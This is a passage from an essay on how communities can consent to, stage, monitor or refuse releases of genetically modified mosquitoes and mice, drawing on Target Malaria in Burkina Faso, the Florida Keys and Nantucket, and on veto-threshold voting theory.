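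Surveys have an advantage over referendums, because a random sample includes people who would not vote or come to a meeting. *Large-scale releases and establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that independent consultants carried out the surveys for releases covering three million people in Colombia. But a survey only measures opinion, so somebody still has to decide how much opposition is too much. None of these projects seems to have published a threshold in advance.

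### The proposal for consent assemblies

A deliberative mini-public is a randomly selected, demographically balanced group that studies a question, deliberates and reports. Ireland has used them on abortion and same-sex marriage, France on climate policy, and AI companies have supported similar exercises. Kyi and colleagues want to adapt them into consent assemblies, which would give or refuse consent to a use of data on behalf of a wider population. Their procedure has six steps:

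1. *Request.* A company or regulator describes in writing what it wants to do with the data, why, and the likely effects.
2. *Selection.* A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, invites people at random and draws a balanced group from those who volunteer. Existing mini-publics send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to fill 30 to 200 places.
3. *Learning.* Members question the company, regulators, campaigners and independent experts.
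4. *Deliberation.* They discuss the request in small groups and together, and ideally negotiate terms with the company.
5. *Outcome.* They accept, reject or set conditions. Only a recommendation that at least 75% of them support goes forward.
6. *Renewal.* A new group meets when the technology or the law changes.

One of their two fictional examples concerns AI training. A start-up offers to buy images that people have uploaded to several online platforms. The users agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before image generators existed, and their photographs show other people who never agreed. The platforms cannot trace everyone, so they request an assembly. The data protection authority selects both users and non-users, and holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people because AI systems have harmed these groups before. After hearing from the companies and from independent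 lawyers and technologists, the assembly refuses consent, deciding that the users' earlier agreement did not cover a use nobody could have foreseen.

The example shows how an assembly could represent people in the background of a photograph, whom a consent notice never reaches. Kyi and colleagues invented the outcome, so it is not evidence that a real assembly would refuse. They describe their paper as theoretical and call for empirical work. They also warn that the group's choice may override an individual's, that assemblies take time, and that companies may try to manipulate them. To protect individual choice, they suggest letting people opt out, which could work for some data but not for a mosquito release.

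Evidence from other mini-publics suggests that members can reach broad agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three quarters of proposed policies won more than 90% support from members. This may be because discussion brings members' views closer together, though members may also drop the proposals that divide them. An assembly asked to consent to a particular release has less room to drop or soften the proposal, so it might not agree as easily.

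Kyi and colleagues do not explain what happens if neither side reaches the 75% threshold. If 60 of 100 members want to refuse and 40 want to accept, the assembly makes no recommendation. Any 26 members can therefore block a recommendation, which stops the company if it must wait for consent but protects it if it may continue until the assembly refuses. The organisers would need to settle which rule applies before the assembly meets.

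A refusal may not last either, because the company can revise its proposal and take it to a new assembly with new members. If each assembly had an independent 20% chance of accepting, a company that tried five times would have a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. A minimum interval between requests, or a requirement that the proposal change substantially, would make repeated attempts harder.

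Random selection can also miss a small group with a lot at stake. Key Haven has about 1,000 of the roughly 75,000 people in the Keys. An assembly of 100 drawn from all the Keys would have one or two members from Key Haven on average, and about a quarter of the time it would have none. Kyi and colleagues' separate assemblies for particular groups could solve this, but if a group's assembly disagreed with the general one, the organisers would have to choose between them, as the board in Florida had to choose between two conflicting results.

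### A theory of how many objectors are enough

None of these methods settles how large a minority must be before its objection should stop something. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this question mathematically. An election picks one winner, but in their model a society decides which options are acceptable. Several may pass, or none, and somebody chooses among the survivors later. Each person ranks the options and also marks which ones they approve of. The theory includes three rules that matter here:

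- *Approval threshold.* An option passes if at least a fixed share of people approve of it, such as half.
- *Disapproval veto core.* A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and place it low enough in their rankings. A larger group can block options that it ranks higher.
- *Approval-weighted veto core.* This works in the same way, but compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole population.

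To state the two veto rules exactly, let n be the number of people and s the number in the objecting group. Let a be the number who approve of the option, and let b be the share of all the options that every objector ranks above it. The group blocks the option under the veto core if

b > 1 − s/n

and under the approval-weighted core if

s/a > 1 − b.

Suppose 100 people consider four options for controlling mosquitoes: a release, more bed nets, indoor spraying and no change. A united minority ranks the release last and disapproves of it, while everyone else approves of it. The objectors prefer three of the four options to the release, so b is 0.75.

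With a 50% threshold, the release fails only if fewer than 50 of the 100 people approve of it, so blocking it takes 51 objectors. Under the veto core, blocking it takes 26, because s/100 must be greater than 0.25, where s is the number of objectors. Under the approval-weighted core, s/(100 − s) must be greater than 0.25, so blocking it takes 21 objectors, since 20 against 80 supporters make exactly 0.25 and 21 against 79 make about 0.27.

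The objectors must be united. If one of the 26 ranked the release third, including that person would weaken the group's case, but the other 25 would be too few to block the release under the veto core. Under the approval-weighted rule, lukewarm support for the release helps the objectors. If only 50 people approved of it and the rest disliked it mildly, 13 people who ranked it last could block it.

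Dong and colleagues measure these differences by veto power, the share of the available options that a group of s people out of n can exclude whatever everyone else wants. Under the veto core, this share is s/n, so a quarter of the people can exclude a quarter of the options. Under the approval-weighted core, it is s/(n − s) for groups of up to half the population, so 10 people out of 100 can exclude 11% of the options, hardly more than their share, but 40 can exclude 67%. Under a majority threshold, a minority has no veto power.

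They then applied the rules to five datasets, including election surveys, opinions about who should receive a kidney, and simulated votes. In the dataset closest to the example, people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, the majority threshold let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. The same happened in 37 of the 60 kidney cases.

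The veto core had the opposite fault of accepting options that most people disapproved of. It did so in 52 of the 319 cases and in all 60 kidney cases, where the least popular option it accepted typically had only 8% approval. When disapproval is widespread but scattered, no united group forms to block the option. The approval-weighted core had neither fault, and mathematically it cannot, because any option it accepts must have at least half the people's approval and survive the ordinary veto core. The experiments mainly show how often the other two rules go wrong on realistic opinions.

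All three rules can also accept a controversial option when an uncontroversial one exists. In 175 of the 319 cases, everyone approved of at least one answer, yet in most of these cases each rule also accepted answers that somebody had rejected. Dong and colleagues add a filter that removes every option without unanimous approval if at least one option has it. This seems sensible for a village. If everyone would accept bed nets and some people reject the release, the project should have to explain why bed nets are not enough. But the filter doesn't account for how well each option works, and an option that everyone accepts may prevent little malaria.

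The theory assumes that people report their opinions truthfully. Under either veto rule, someone who mildly dislikes a release has a reason to rank it last, because this gives objectors more power. Organisers should expect villagers who discuss how to vote to notice this incentive.

### Who writes the list of options

The number of objectors needed also depends on how many options are on the list. If the 100 people choose only between "release" and "no release", b falls to 0.5. The veto core then requires 51 objectors, the same as a majority, and the approval-weighted core requires 34. The removed alternatives gave the minority more power, even though they may have had little support.

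A list can also contain several versions of the release, such as releases in different streets or at different times of year. If it offers three versions and "no release", objectors who want none of the versions can easily block the one they dislike most. But they prefer only "no release" to the version they dislike least, so b for that version is 0.25, and blocking all three versions takes many more people.

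| Options on the list | Majority threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release; no release | 51 | 51 | 34 |
| Release; three alternatives to it | 51 | 26 | 21 |
| Release; nine alternatives to it | 51 | 11 | 10 |
| Three versions of release; no release (to block all three) | 51 | 76 | 43 |

Someone who knew roughly how many people objected could therefore determine the outcome by choosing which options to list. Under the approval-weighted core, 30 objectors cannot block a release on a two-option list, but they can if the list's writer adds two more alternatives. Forty objectors can block a release on a two-option list, but if the writer splits it into three versions, they cannot block all three. The formulas count options without measuring how different they are, so releases on a Monday, a Tuesday and a Wednesday would count as three options.

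This trick doesn't work with a majority threshold, but whoever writes the question can still leave out what people would have preferred. Voters in the Keys could say only yes or no to Oxitec's trial. The district later turned to another company's male mosquitoes, which carry Wolbachia and whose matings produce eggs that do not hatch (Keys Weekly's *BITER FIGHTERS*). Some people who voted no in 2016 might have accepted that method.

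The party that wants permission should not write the list of options alone. A reasonable arrangement would let the project team and its opponents each propose options, and have an independent body merge any that differ only in detail. That body should publish the list and the decision rule before anyone knows how people intend to vote.

### The case for and against a minority veto

The main argument for a veto is that residents cannot opt out of a release, and most poor villagers cannot afford to move away. The majority that votes for a release may also bear little of the risk. A veto requires supporters to find a version that objectors can tolerate. In the Florida Keys, the trial moved elsewhere because Key Haven voted against it, although the board was free to ignore the vote.

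The opposing argument starts from the same fact. A villager who wants protection cannot limit a gene drive release to her own land, and she cannot easily move away from malaria. If 21 people can stop a release that 79 want, those 79 have to keep living with the existing mosquitoes. Most of the people malaria kills are young children in Africa, who have no vote. A household with screened windows and money for a doctor also risks less by refusing than a household with neither.

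Refusing a method that is known to work can cause considerable harm. Hien and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in which Wolbachia releases reduced dengue by 77%. If a similar district expected 100 cases a year, a two-year veto would mean about 154 extra cases. Rosen's *Mosquitoes are a choice* describes the United States as a country that could eliminate the problem but has delayed for fifteen years. The country reported almost 4,000 dengue cases in 2024, against an average of 830 a year over the previous decade.

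But Rosen blames regulators for the delay, and many of those infected probably caught dengue abroad, so the figures do not show how much harm a local veto does. The harm also depends on what people are refusing. The sterile males released in Bana could not have reduced malaria, so a refusal there would have slowed the research, deprived the researchers of information, and delayed any eventual benefit. Refusing a proven method during an epidemic could lead to deaths within months. It was easier for Key Haven's residents to say no in 2016 because the Keys had no local cases of Zika, the disease that had prompted the trial.

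A veto also gives its holders bargaining power. Objectors could use it to win better monitoring, but they could also demand money for their votes. Requiring them to give reasons would help a little, since the project could then address a fear about bites or change the site. But the veto cannot depend on those reasons if the project decides which ones are good enough.

A minority veto is easiest to justify when the objectors face a serious effect they cannot escape, the release would be hard to reverse, and other protection is available in the meantime. It is hardest to justify when a release can be stopped within weeks and the disease is killing people now. Most proposals fall between these cases, and neighbouring communities may reasonably choose different thresholds.

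### Whether the status quo deserves special standing

Dong and colleagues treat "no release" as an option that people can block like any other. This can have the odd result that no option has consent. In the county vote in the Keys, 58% supported the trial and 42% opposed it. If voters approved only of the side they voted for, either group could block the other's option under the approval-weighted core, since blocking one of two options takes just over a third.

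If nobody agrees on anything, the mosquitoes stay as they are, so in practice the objectors would win. A rule that formally favours neither side can still favour the status quo. The ordinary veto core avoids this because it always leaves at least one option. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that any rule giving groups more veto power than their share of the population will sometimes reject every option. A community that wants stronger protection for minorities therefore has to decide what happens when every option is rejected.

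One reason to favour the status quo is that a refusal usually leaves the choice open. A village that refuses a self-sustaining gene drive this year can accept it next year, but a village that accepts one may never be able to undo it. This is a strong reason to refuse gene drives but a weak one to refuse sterile males. However, accepting later cannot help people who die of malaria in the meantime.

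Another reason is responsibility. If a release harms someone, the project caused the harm, whereas no one deliberately gave the village malaria. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and law and medicine often reflect this view. But the distinction mostly concerns what the project may do. It is less clear why it should also decide what villagers may choose for themselves when most of them would rather take the new risk than keep the old one.

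The status quo is also partly a result of earlier decisions, and coming first does not make it acceptable. The Keys district has six aircraft for spraying insecticide but kills only an estimated 30 to 50% of its *Aedes aegypti*, Science News reported. Residents live with both the insecticide and the remaining mosquitoes, and nobody asked each household to consent to either.

Philosophers sometimes check for bias toward the status quo by reversing the case. Suppose the modified mosquitoes already lived in the village and malaria was rare. If a third of the residents wanted the old mosquitoes back, few people would think they were entitled to them. This suggests that most of the objection to the original release is to change itself. Part of the objection would remain, though, because residents considering a first release lack the experience with modified mosquitoes that residents in the reversed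 case would have.

The less is known about a release's effects and the harder they are to reverse, the more support the release should probably need. For sterile males, a majority of the release community could be enough. For a first self-sustaining gene drive, a third of the community, or even fewer, could reasonably be able to block the release. A refusal should also have a review date, so that people can reconsider it if the disease gets worse or if they learn enough from another place's experience to answer their questions.

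## Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing agreement

A community that can review a refusal should also be able to review an acceptance. But after a self-sustaining release, withdrawing agreement may no longer stop the spread, so the community needs to decide in stages and make its most careful decision before the irreversible step.

It can be hard to tell which step that is. In 1991 Australian researchers imported a calicivirus that kills rabbits and tested it on Wardang Island as a way to control the country's invasive rabbits. Najjar, Normandin and colleagues (2018), in *Driving towards ecotechnologies*, recount that the virus escaped to the mainland in 1995, possibly on flies carried by the wind, and spread across the continent. New Zealand refused an application to import it in 1996, but farmers smuggled it into the country the following year.

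Najjar and colleagues doubt that anyone could run a field trial of a self-sustaining gene drive without a substantial risk of unintended spread. Malaria is so harmful that people would probably move the insects to new places even if this were illegal. If that is right, the first field trial of such a drive would in effect be its full release.

### Target Malaria's three stages

Target Malaria planned to reach a gene drive by way of two strains that do not carry one.

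| Stage | What the modification does | What the stage is for | What remains if the village later withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile males | Eggs fertilised by these males do not develop | Measuring survival and movement; gaining experience with permits and village agreement | Nothing, once the males die |
| Fertile male-bias strain | Carriers have mostly sons, and some offspring inherit the modification | Learning how a modification persists and spreads, and how to reach agreement about it | The modification, until it fades over some generations |
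| Gene drive | Carriers pass it to nearly all offspring | Reducing malaria | A modification that keeps spreading |

Males of the first two strains carry a gene for an enzyme that cuts up the X chromosome in their sperm. In the sterile-male strain, the enzyme also destroys the X chromosome that the embryo receives from its mother, so the embryo dies. In the male-bias strain, the enzyme damages the X chromosome only while sperm are forming, so most of the working sperm carry a Y chromosome and most of the offspring are male.

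For a village, however, the sterile and fertile strains are very different. Bana agreed to host insects that would leave no descendants. A fertile strain could persist into the next year or spread to another village, and its few daughters bite. A gene drive would also be permanent and aim to greatly reduce a species. Agreement to the sterile males therefore could not cover either later strain. The group that has to agree also changes, because each strain reaches further than the one before.

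According to Sykes and colleagues, the experts at Target Malaria's workshop also concluded that a community needs several decision points. Later stages need more careful agreement, but there may be less time to reach it, because the project doubts that it can spend as long in each later village as it did in Bana.

The early stages also leave some questions about the last one unanswered. Releasing a male-bias strain could show what happens when a village has fewer mosquitoes, but not how quickly a drive would cross a region or whether mosquitoes would become resistant to it. Najjar and colleagues call it a critical question whether African communities will accept trials of other strains as an adequate substitute for a trial of the drive itself.

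### What the 2019 release showed

On 1 July 2019 the team released 14,850 dye-marked males in the centre of Bana. Over the next 20 days, collectors recaptured 527 of them in swarms and inside houses. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) compared the sterile males with their unmodified siblings. The numbers released come from *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, by Franck Yao, who led the field team.

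| | Sterile males | Unmodified siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 6,428 | 8,422 |
| Recaptured | 145 (2.3%) | 382 (4.5%) |
| Estimated chance of surviving each day | 68% | 84% |
| Estimated average lifespan | 2.6 to 3.9 days | 5.2 to 7.5 days |
| Average distance from release point when caught | 137 m | 171 m |
| Longest distance | 497 m | 1,678 m |

The sterile males lived about half as long as their siblings, and collectors caught none after day 11. They joined mating swarms, but the team did not measure how well they competed for mates. The team estimated that the village had 28,000 to 37,000 wild males, a number it would need to plan a larger release.

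Collectors found the sterile males closer to the release point than their siblings, and the paper's abstract describes them as less mobile. But the model Yao and colleagues fitted to the swarm catches suggests that the sterile males moved slightly more per day. They probably covered less ground because they died sooner. This matters for the next stage because a healthier strain could travel further than the 2019 figures suggest.

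The team then monitored the village for seven months and found no modified mosquitoes among about 1,090 tested. That was the expected result for a sterile strain, but the sampling would have been too sparse for a fertile one. If a share f of mosquitoes carry a modification, a random sample of n mosquitoes misses it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of detecting a modification carried by 1% of mosquitoes, a team must test about 300. The team tested that many in each of the first three months, but only ten in December and January together. A random sample of ten would miss a modification carried by 1% of mosquitoes 90% of the time.

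### Drives that run out or need large numbers

Some researchers want to design gene drives that a community could still refuse or reverse. A *daisy drive* is a chain of genetic elements, none of which can copy itself. In a chain of three, element C makes B spread, and B makes A, which carries the desired trait, spread. Nothing makes C spread, so the drive eventually stops.

A simple count shows how much this slows the drive. Suppose the population is stable, with each animal leaving two surviving offspring on average. Suppose also that copying is perfect, the elements do no harm, and carriers mate only with wild animals. One released animal with two copies of each element will have two offspring that carry C, and the number of C carriers then stays at two. The number of B carriers rises by two each generation (2, 4, 6, 8), and the number of A carriers rises by the previous generation's number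 of B carriers (2, 4, 8, 14, 22). By the tenth generation, 92 animals carry A, whereas the carriers of a self-sustaining drive would double every generation and reach 1,024.

In practice, the elements are likely to make their carriers slightly less fit, so natural selection removes C. Without C, B loses its advantage and declines, and then A does too. A village that changes its mind can stop the releases and wait for the daisy drive to run out. Until then, the modification may still spread to nearby populations.

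A *threshold drive* spreads only where it is already common. One way to make such a drive is to swap pieces between two chromosomes, so that animals with one altered set and one normal set lose half their offspring. If p is the share of altered sets, and animals with two altered sets are healthy, a simple model gives the share in the next generation as:

p′ = p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p(1 − p))]

The threshold in this model is 50%. A drive that starts at 40% falls to 17% in five generations and 1% in ten, while one that starts at 60% rises to 83% and then 99%. So if a few altered mosquitoes strayed into a village that had refused the drive, it would die out there. A village that accepted the drive and later regretted it could remove it by having ordinary mosquitoes released until the altered share fell below half.

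The drawback is that a single release in Bana would have had to outnumber the wild mosquitoes, of which there were 56,000 to 74,000 if the village had as many females as males. About half of the released mosquitoes would have had to be females, which bite, because males alone can give each of their offspring only one altered set. A village might reasonably prefer a daisy drive, even though it protects the neighbours less well.

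Najjar and colleagues also describe a combined drive that runs out and then persists only where it has passed a threshold. They consider it the best design for letting each community decide for itself. One of them, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, is an inventor on patents covering several of these designs, so he has an interest in their success.

Much of this work is still modelling. Researchers have made threshold systems work in laboratory fruit flies, including one based on swapped chromosome pieces. They have also built two-part drives, the shortest possible daisy chain, in mosquitoes. The evidence for longer chains comes mainly from models, and nobody has field-tested threshold systems or daisy chains.

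Researchers have also tested ways to reverse a self-sustaining drive in the laboratory. In fruit flies, they have used a second genetic element to cut out or replace the first. Another approach uses a protein that blocks the drive's cutting enzyme. In 2021, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a single release of males carrying this protein had stopped a drive from wiping out caged *Anopheles gambiae*.

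Treating a region would be much harder than treating a cage, because the remedy would have to catch up with a drive that had already begun spreading. In some models, the drive and its remedy both persist. The remedy is also a genetic modification that either spreads or requires the release of large numbers of modified mosquitoes, so people who regretted the first release would have to accept another. And if the drive had already eliminated the local mosquitoes, blocking it would not bring them back. A developer can therefore fairly describe reversal to a village as a subject of research, but not as a safeguard.

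### The Lyme disease project on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard

Esvelt's own project, Mice Against Ticks, shows that the first stage can begin with community meetings, before any experiments. The project aims to reduce Lyme disease by giving white-footed mice antibodies that their offspring inherit. These mice infect many of the ticks that later bite people. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers held a workshop in December 2015 and then approached the health boards of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. In June 2016 they presented their options to about 30 people on Nantucket. The next month they spoke to health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 people at a library there.

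Residents could comment on three matters:

- *The type of immunity*: whether the mice should resist Lyme disease, ticks or both. A show of hands and later conversations favoured both.
- *The source of the DNA*: whether to use only DNA from white-footed mice or also DNA from other species. The researchers did not ask for a show of hands, but conversations after the meetings suggested that a smaller majority preferred only native DNA.
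- *The method of release*: whether to release many mice or use a daisy drive to spread the trait from fewer. The researchers said the daisy drive was still theoretical.

The preference for native DNA settled the third matter, because the drive would have needed CRISPR genes from outside the species. That preference was weaker evidence than a vote against gene drives would have been, because the researchers inferred it from informal conversations with people who had chosen to attend. The researchers had also already ruled out a self-sustaining drive, and Esvelt advised Nantucket against using gene drives at all, according to Scientific American's *Can Scientists Convince the Public to Accept CRISPR and Gene Drives?* But they heard from residents early enough for those views to change the design, before anyone had spent years on it.

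Without a drive, the project has to release many mice. Buchthal and colleagues give the example of adding 300 engineered mice in spring to a field with 100 wild ones. They expect food shortages and predators to keep the autumn population within its usual maximum of 500 to 800. The immunity should fade over decades because it does not help the mice breed. If residents wanted it gone sooner, the team could trap mice and release ordinary ones, although this would be a big job on an inhabited island.

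Each island's health authorities appointed a steering committee that included a vocal sceptic. One member on Nantucket was Danica Connors, a herbalist who told WGBH (2017) that 85% of her clients had Lyme disease and called herself a "healthy skeptic". She seems a good choice because she had reasons to want the project to work but still asked what harm it might do. However, the other members can outvote a single sceptic, so appointing one does not give opponents a veto.

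The committees are not expected to make the final decision. In MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*, the chairman of Nantucket's Board of Health says that it would not be fair for the board to decide and that the plan would have to pass Town Meeting, where the island's voters make local decisions. Martha's Vineyard has six towns and no single assembly, so the towns could disagree about mice that cross between them. Summer residents and tourists, who increase the islands' population tenfold, cannot vote even though they can also catch Lyme disease.

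By 2026 the project had tested engineered mice in the laboratory but had not released any. Buchthal, Chory and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention*, engineered laboratory mice to make an antibody against the Lyme bacterium. They put ten ticks on each mouse, from a batch in which 70% were infected. Three weeks later they let uninfected ticks feed on the mice, and 80% of the engineered mice did not infect any of them. The team has since learned to engineer white-footed mice, but has not yet given them the antibody genes. The antibody tested also came from another mouse species, so it is not the all-native version that residents preferred.

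The next step would be a trial on small, mostly uninhabited islands, where the team has been collecting data for several years. It would compare islands that receive resistant mice with islands that receive the same number of ordinary mice, and with an island left alone. This would separate the effects of the immunity from the effects of adding mice. Federal regulators would first have to approve the trial, and there is no clear precedent for releasing engineered mammals. Graziadei (2024) reports in *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* that residents at a meeting in October 2024 asked about hawks and other predators that eat mice. Esvelt replied that the antibody should not harm them, but that the team would need to check this in the trial.

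Before they vote, islanders will also need a reliable figure for how common the disease is. Najjar and colleagues write that tick-borne disease has affected over 40% of Nantucket's residents, while the 2019 paper gives 40% of households. In a June 2026 news report, *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution*, McGreal writes that roughly 15% of residents have had Lyme disease. These figures measure different things, but they differ enough to change how much risk a voter would accept.

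### What should follow a yes

Once a community agrees to a release, it needs a way to check whether the project is keeping to the terms. On Nantucket, an independent safety board would evaluate the island trial and report to residents before they decide about their own island, according to the MIT Media Lab. In Bana, the project did its own monitoring. It discussed with villagers which parts of the work they wanted to join, so they could see the procedure for themselves. But villagers who catch mosquitoes for a project still depend on its laboratory to tell them which ones are modified. An outside laboratory could test a share of the samples at little extra cost.

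People also need somewhere to complain. Target Malaria's audit before the release checked whether the project had a complaints system at each level, from the village to the nation, and whether people could explain how to use it. The project also asked groups to nominate contacts, who passed on news and brought back questions. These arrangements are useful for practical problems, such as a collector entering a house without permission, but less suitable for complaints about the project itself. The village's agreement form gave contact details for the ethics committee of the researchers' own institute. A complainant should be able to reach someone outside that institute who has the power to pause the work.

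Researchers should report their results to the village before publishing them in a journal. The main scientific paper on the Bana release appeared in February 2022, more than two and a half years after the mosquitoes were released. Peer review takes time, but a team can explain within weeks how many mosquitoes it caught, how far they had flown and whether anything unexpected happened. The agreement should set a date for this and commit the team to reporting bad results as well as good ones.

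The parties should also write down in advance what would require a new decision. For a fertile strain, the triggers could include:

- monitors find modified insects outside the agreed area, or after the date by which the modification should have disappeared;
- monitors catch too few insects to know whether this has happened;
- another biting species, or another disease, increases beyond an agreed level;
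- the team wants to change the strain, the site or the number of insects;
- a better alternative, such as a more effective vaccine, becomes available.

The agreement should say whether releases stop automatically while the community decides, and what withdrawal would achieve. Reversing a threshold drive requires breeding and releasing ordinary mosquitoes, so the money for that should be set aside before the first release. After a self-sustaining release, residents could still end the household collections and the team's visits, but the modified mosquitoes would remain.

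Compensation seems to be the least developed part. Pare Toe and colleagues list the contents of the form that Bana's representatives signed, and the list does not include payment for harm. This mattered little for a few thousand sterile males. With a persistent strain, a resident who fell ill would find it almost impossible to prove that the release was responsible, because people there already fall ill from mosquito bites. A fairer scheme would pay for specified events, such as an outbreak above an agreed level, without requiring proof of fault. An independent body would need to hold the money, because a project may close before the harm appears.

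### Whether stages make it harder to refuse

Each approval in a staged release can make the next stage harder to refuse, even though the stages are meant to give a community several chances to say no. By the time Bana's representatives signed in 2018, the project had worked there for about six years and had released marked wild mosquitoes several times. Pare Toe and colleagues believe these earlier releases helped residents understand the sterile male release, which followed a similar procedure. That is probably true, but the earlier releases may also have made the sterile male release feel routine.

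Target Malaria's plan adds another pressure to continue, because the benefit comes only at the end. Yao writes that only a gene drive mosquito "would be able to control malaria". A village that has hosted two stages has put up with years of visits without any reduction in malaria, and refusing the third would seem to waste that effort. Researchers and funders feel the same pressure. Official approval can add to it. When the project imported its sterile strain, the national biosafety agency issued the permit before the laboratory's neighbours had formally signed their agreement, so they were deciding about something the state had already allowed.

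Some of this momentum is legitimate. If two releases go as predicted, a village has learned something about the team's competence and may reasonably trust it more. Showing the same results to a similar village that had not taken part could help show whether the host village was responding to evidence or habit. If people there were much more reluctant, the host village might have been influenced by jobs and familiarity, but it might also have known the team better.

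A community can still refuse a staged project if the developers are willing to change course. The Lyme disease team designed its mice without a drive before it had invested much. Jason Delborne, who oversees public engagement for a project on gene drive mice for islands, told Scientific American that his partners had accepted "a pathway to no" from the beginning. That promise is easier to make early on, and it won't be fully tested until a project has a finished organism and a community turns it down.

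A late refusal would be easier if the project had explained its ultimate aim at the start, invited critics to speak and guaranteed the village's paid work. Other precautions concern the stages themselves:

- At each stage, residents compare the proposal with having no release at all. If they compare it only with the previous stage, a series of small steps can lead them to something they would have rejected at the start.
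- Each agreement expires on a fixed date, and the project stops unless the community renews it.
- Funders pay for one stage at a time.

These precautions take time, and people die of malaria in the meantime. A community could therefore quickly renew its agreement for another release of sterile males that resembles the last one. It should repeat the full procedure before accepting a fertile strain, and again before accepting a self-sustaining drive, when its neighbours would also need to take part.

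## When a government overrules a community or effects cross a border

A village can agree to a release through a careful procedure, but the national government has its own power to allow or stop it. People across a border may have no say, even if the modified mosquitoes reach them. Burkina Faso's government stopped Target Malaria's project in 2025, before the project had a gene drive ready to release there. The dispute was therefore about authority within one country, but later stages would have involved its neighbours too.

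### The release at Souroukoudingan

In July 2025 Target Malaria obtained its permits for the second of its three planned strains, the fertile male-bias mosquitoes. The National Biosafety Agency authorised the release on 11 July, and the National Environmental Assessment Agency gave a favourable opinion on 15 July. A national ethics committee also approved the release. Target Malaria reports that the communities at its field sites also agreed, but does not explain in its statement who agreed or how. Those details would be useful because the project's 2017 audit had found weaker understanding in Souroukoudingan than in Bana.

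On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan. They carried no gene drive, but about 95% of their offspring in the laboratory were male, according to T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025). The same day, the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnological Activities (CVAB), a Burkinabè alliance of campaign groups, called on the authorities to suspend the permit and publish the documents behind it.

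A week later, on 18 August, judicial police searched the research institute that ran the project. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, quotes the minutes of a later meeting between the researchers and the science minister. The police sealed offices and laboratories as crime scenes and searched staff and their vehicles, on the grounds that researchers "might be carrying mosquitoes in their pockets". On 22 August the Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The institute's scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and a government team sprayed insecticide in Souroukoudingan to kill the released ones.

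The ministry was reversing a decision that its own biosafety agency had made six weeks earlier. The minister had visited the institute in March 2024 and expressed support. A village that relies on a government permit can therefore lose it if the government changes its mind.

The government could still undo this small release. If the release had been self-sustaining, the government could have closed the laboratory, but neither it nor the village could have recalled the mosquitoes.

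The order to stop all activities also ends the monitoring that would tell residents whether any modified insects survived, unless somebody else takes it over. APA News reports an official assurance that technical services had dealt with the released males. An agreement with a village should name who will continue the monitoring, and who will pay for it, if the state stops the project.

### Who had the authority to stop it

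The ministry announced the halt without explaining it. According to Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, the announcement referred only to two administrative decisions, of 18 and 22 August. Semafor also found no clear reason in it. However, Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, and T-invariant adds that the government called the experiment a threat to sovereignty.

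These reasons treat the decision as the nation's to make. This view has some merit, since fertile mosquitoes can leave the village that accepted them, and the project's last stage was meant to reach much further. But a government that appeals to public opinion should be able to show how it knows what the public thinks. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) reports that Burkina Faso's military rulers revoked the licences of 21 foreign or foreign-funded organisations in June and July 2025. International IDEA's *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* (2026) reports that in January 2026 they dissolved the political parties, which they had already suspended. Steel's argument from democratic consent therefore gives little support to the halt, or to the previous month's permits.

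The critics thought the government had acted on the public's behalf. CVAB (2025) welcomed the halt as protecting the country's "scientific and health sovereignty". The coalition's spokesman, Ali Tapsoba, objected mainly to the planned gene drive, whose effects might be irreversible, and to the import of modified eggs from London and Italy. In an introduction to the coalition's press release, the African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African campaign group, alleged that the project had used "intimidation and fear" to obtain consent and had divided communities with false promises.

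The introduction gives no evidence for the intimidation. If it happened, Souroukoudingan never validly agreed, and the government was right to intervene. But the remedy would have been to suspend the work, investigate, and let an independent body ask the residents again. The coalition's press release does not call for this, although its members had long argued that Target Malaria failed to obtain proper consent. Their demand for the permit documents was stronger. If regulators had published the documents before the mosquitoes were released, critics could have objected while the village was still deciding.

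False claims about the project had also been circulating for more than a year. The Spokesman-Review describes pro-Russian influencers with large followings who blamed Target Malaria's mosquitoes for a deadly dengue outbreak, even though different species transmit dengue and malaria. AFP reports disinformation campaigns on social media sites linked to the government. If that is right, the government's own supporters may have helped cause the lack of public support that it cited.

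The campaign's effect is harder to establish. WHO's *Public Health Infodemic Trends in the African Region* (2024) counted three posts spreading disinformation in Burkina Faso about modified mosquitoes, dengue and the malaria vaccine during one week in March 2024. Together they had 227 likes and 12 comments. T-invariant concludes that Russia coordinated the campaign and doomed the project, but its evidence is partly inference. Its main expert, Joseph Siegle, works at a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. He said that nobody knows exactly how the regime makes decisions, but that it was reasonable to assume Russian agents were involved. A French government agency has warned against overestimating the reach of the main Russian outlet concerned.

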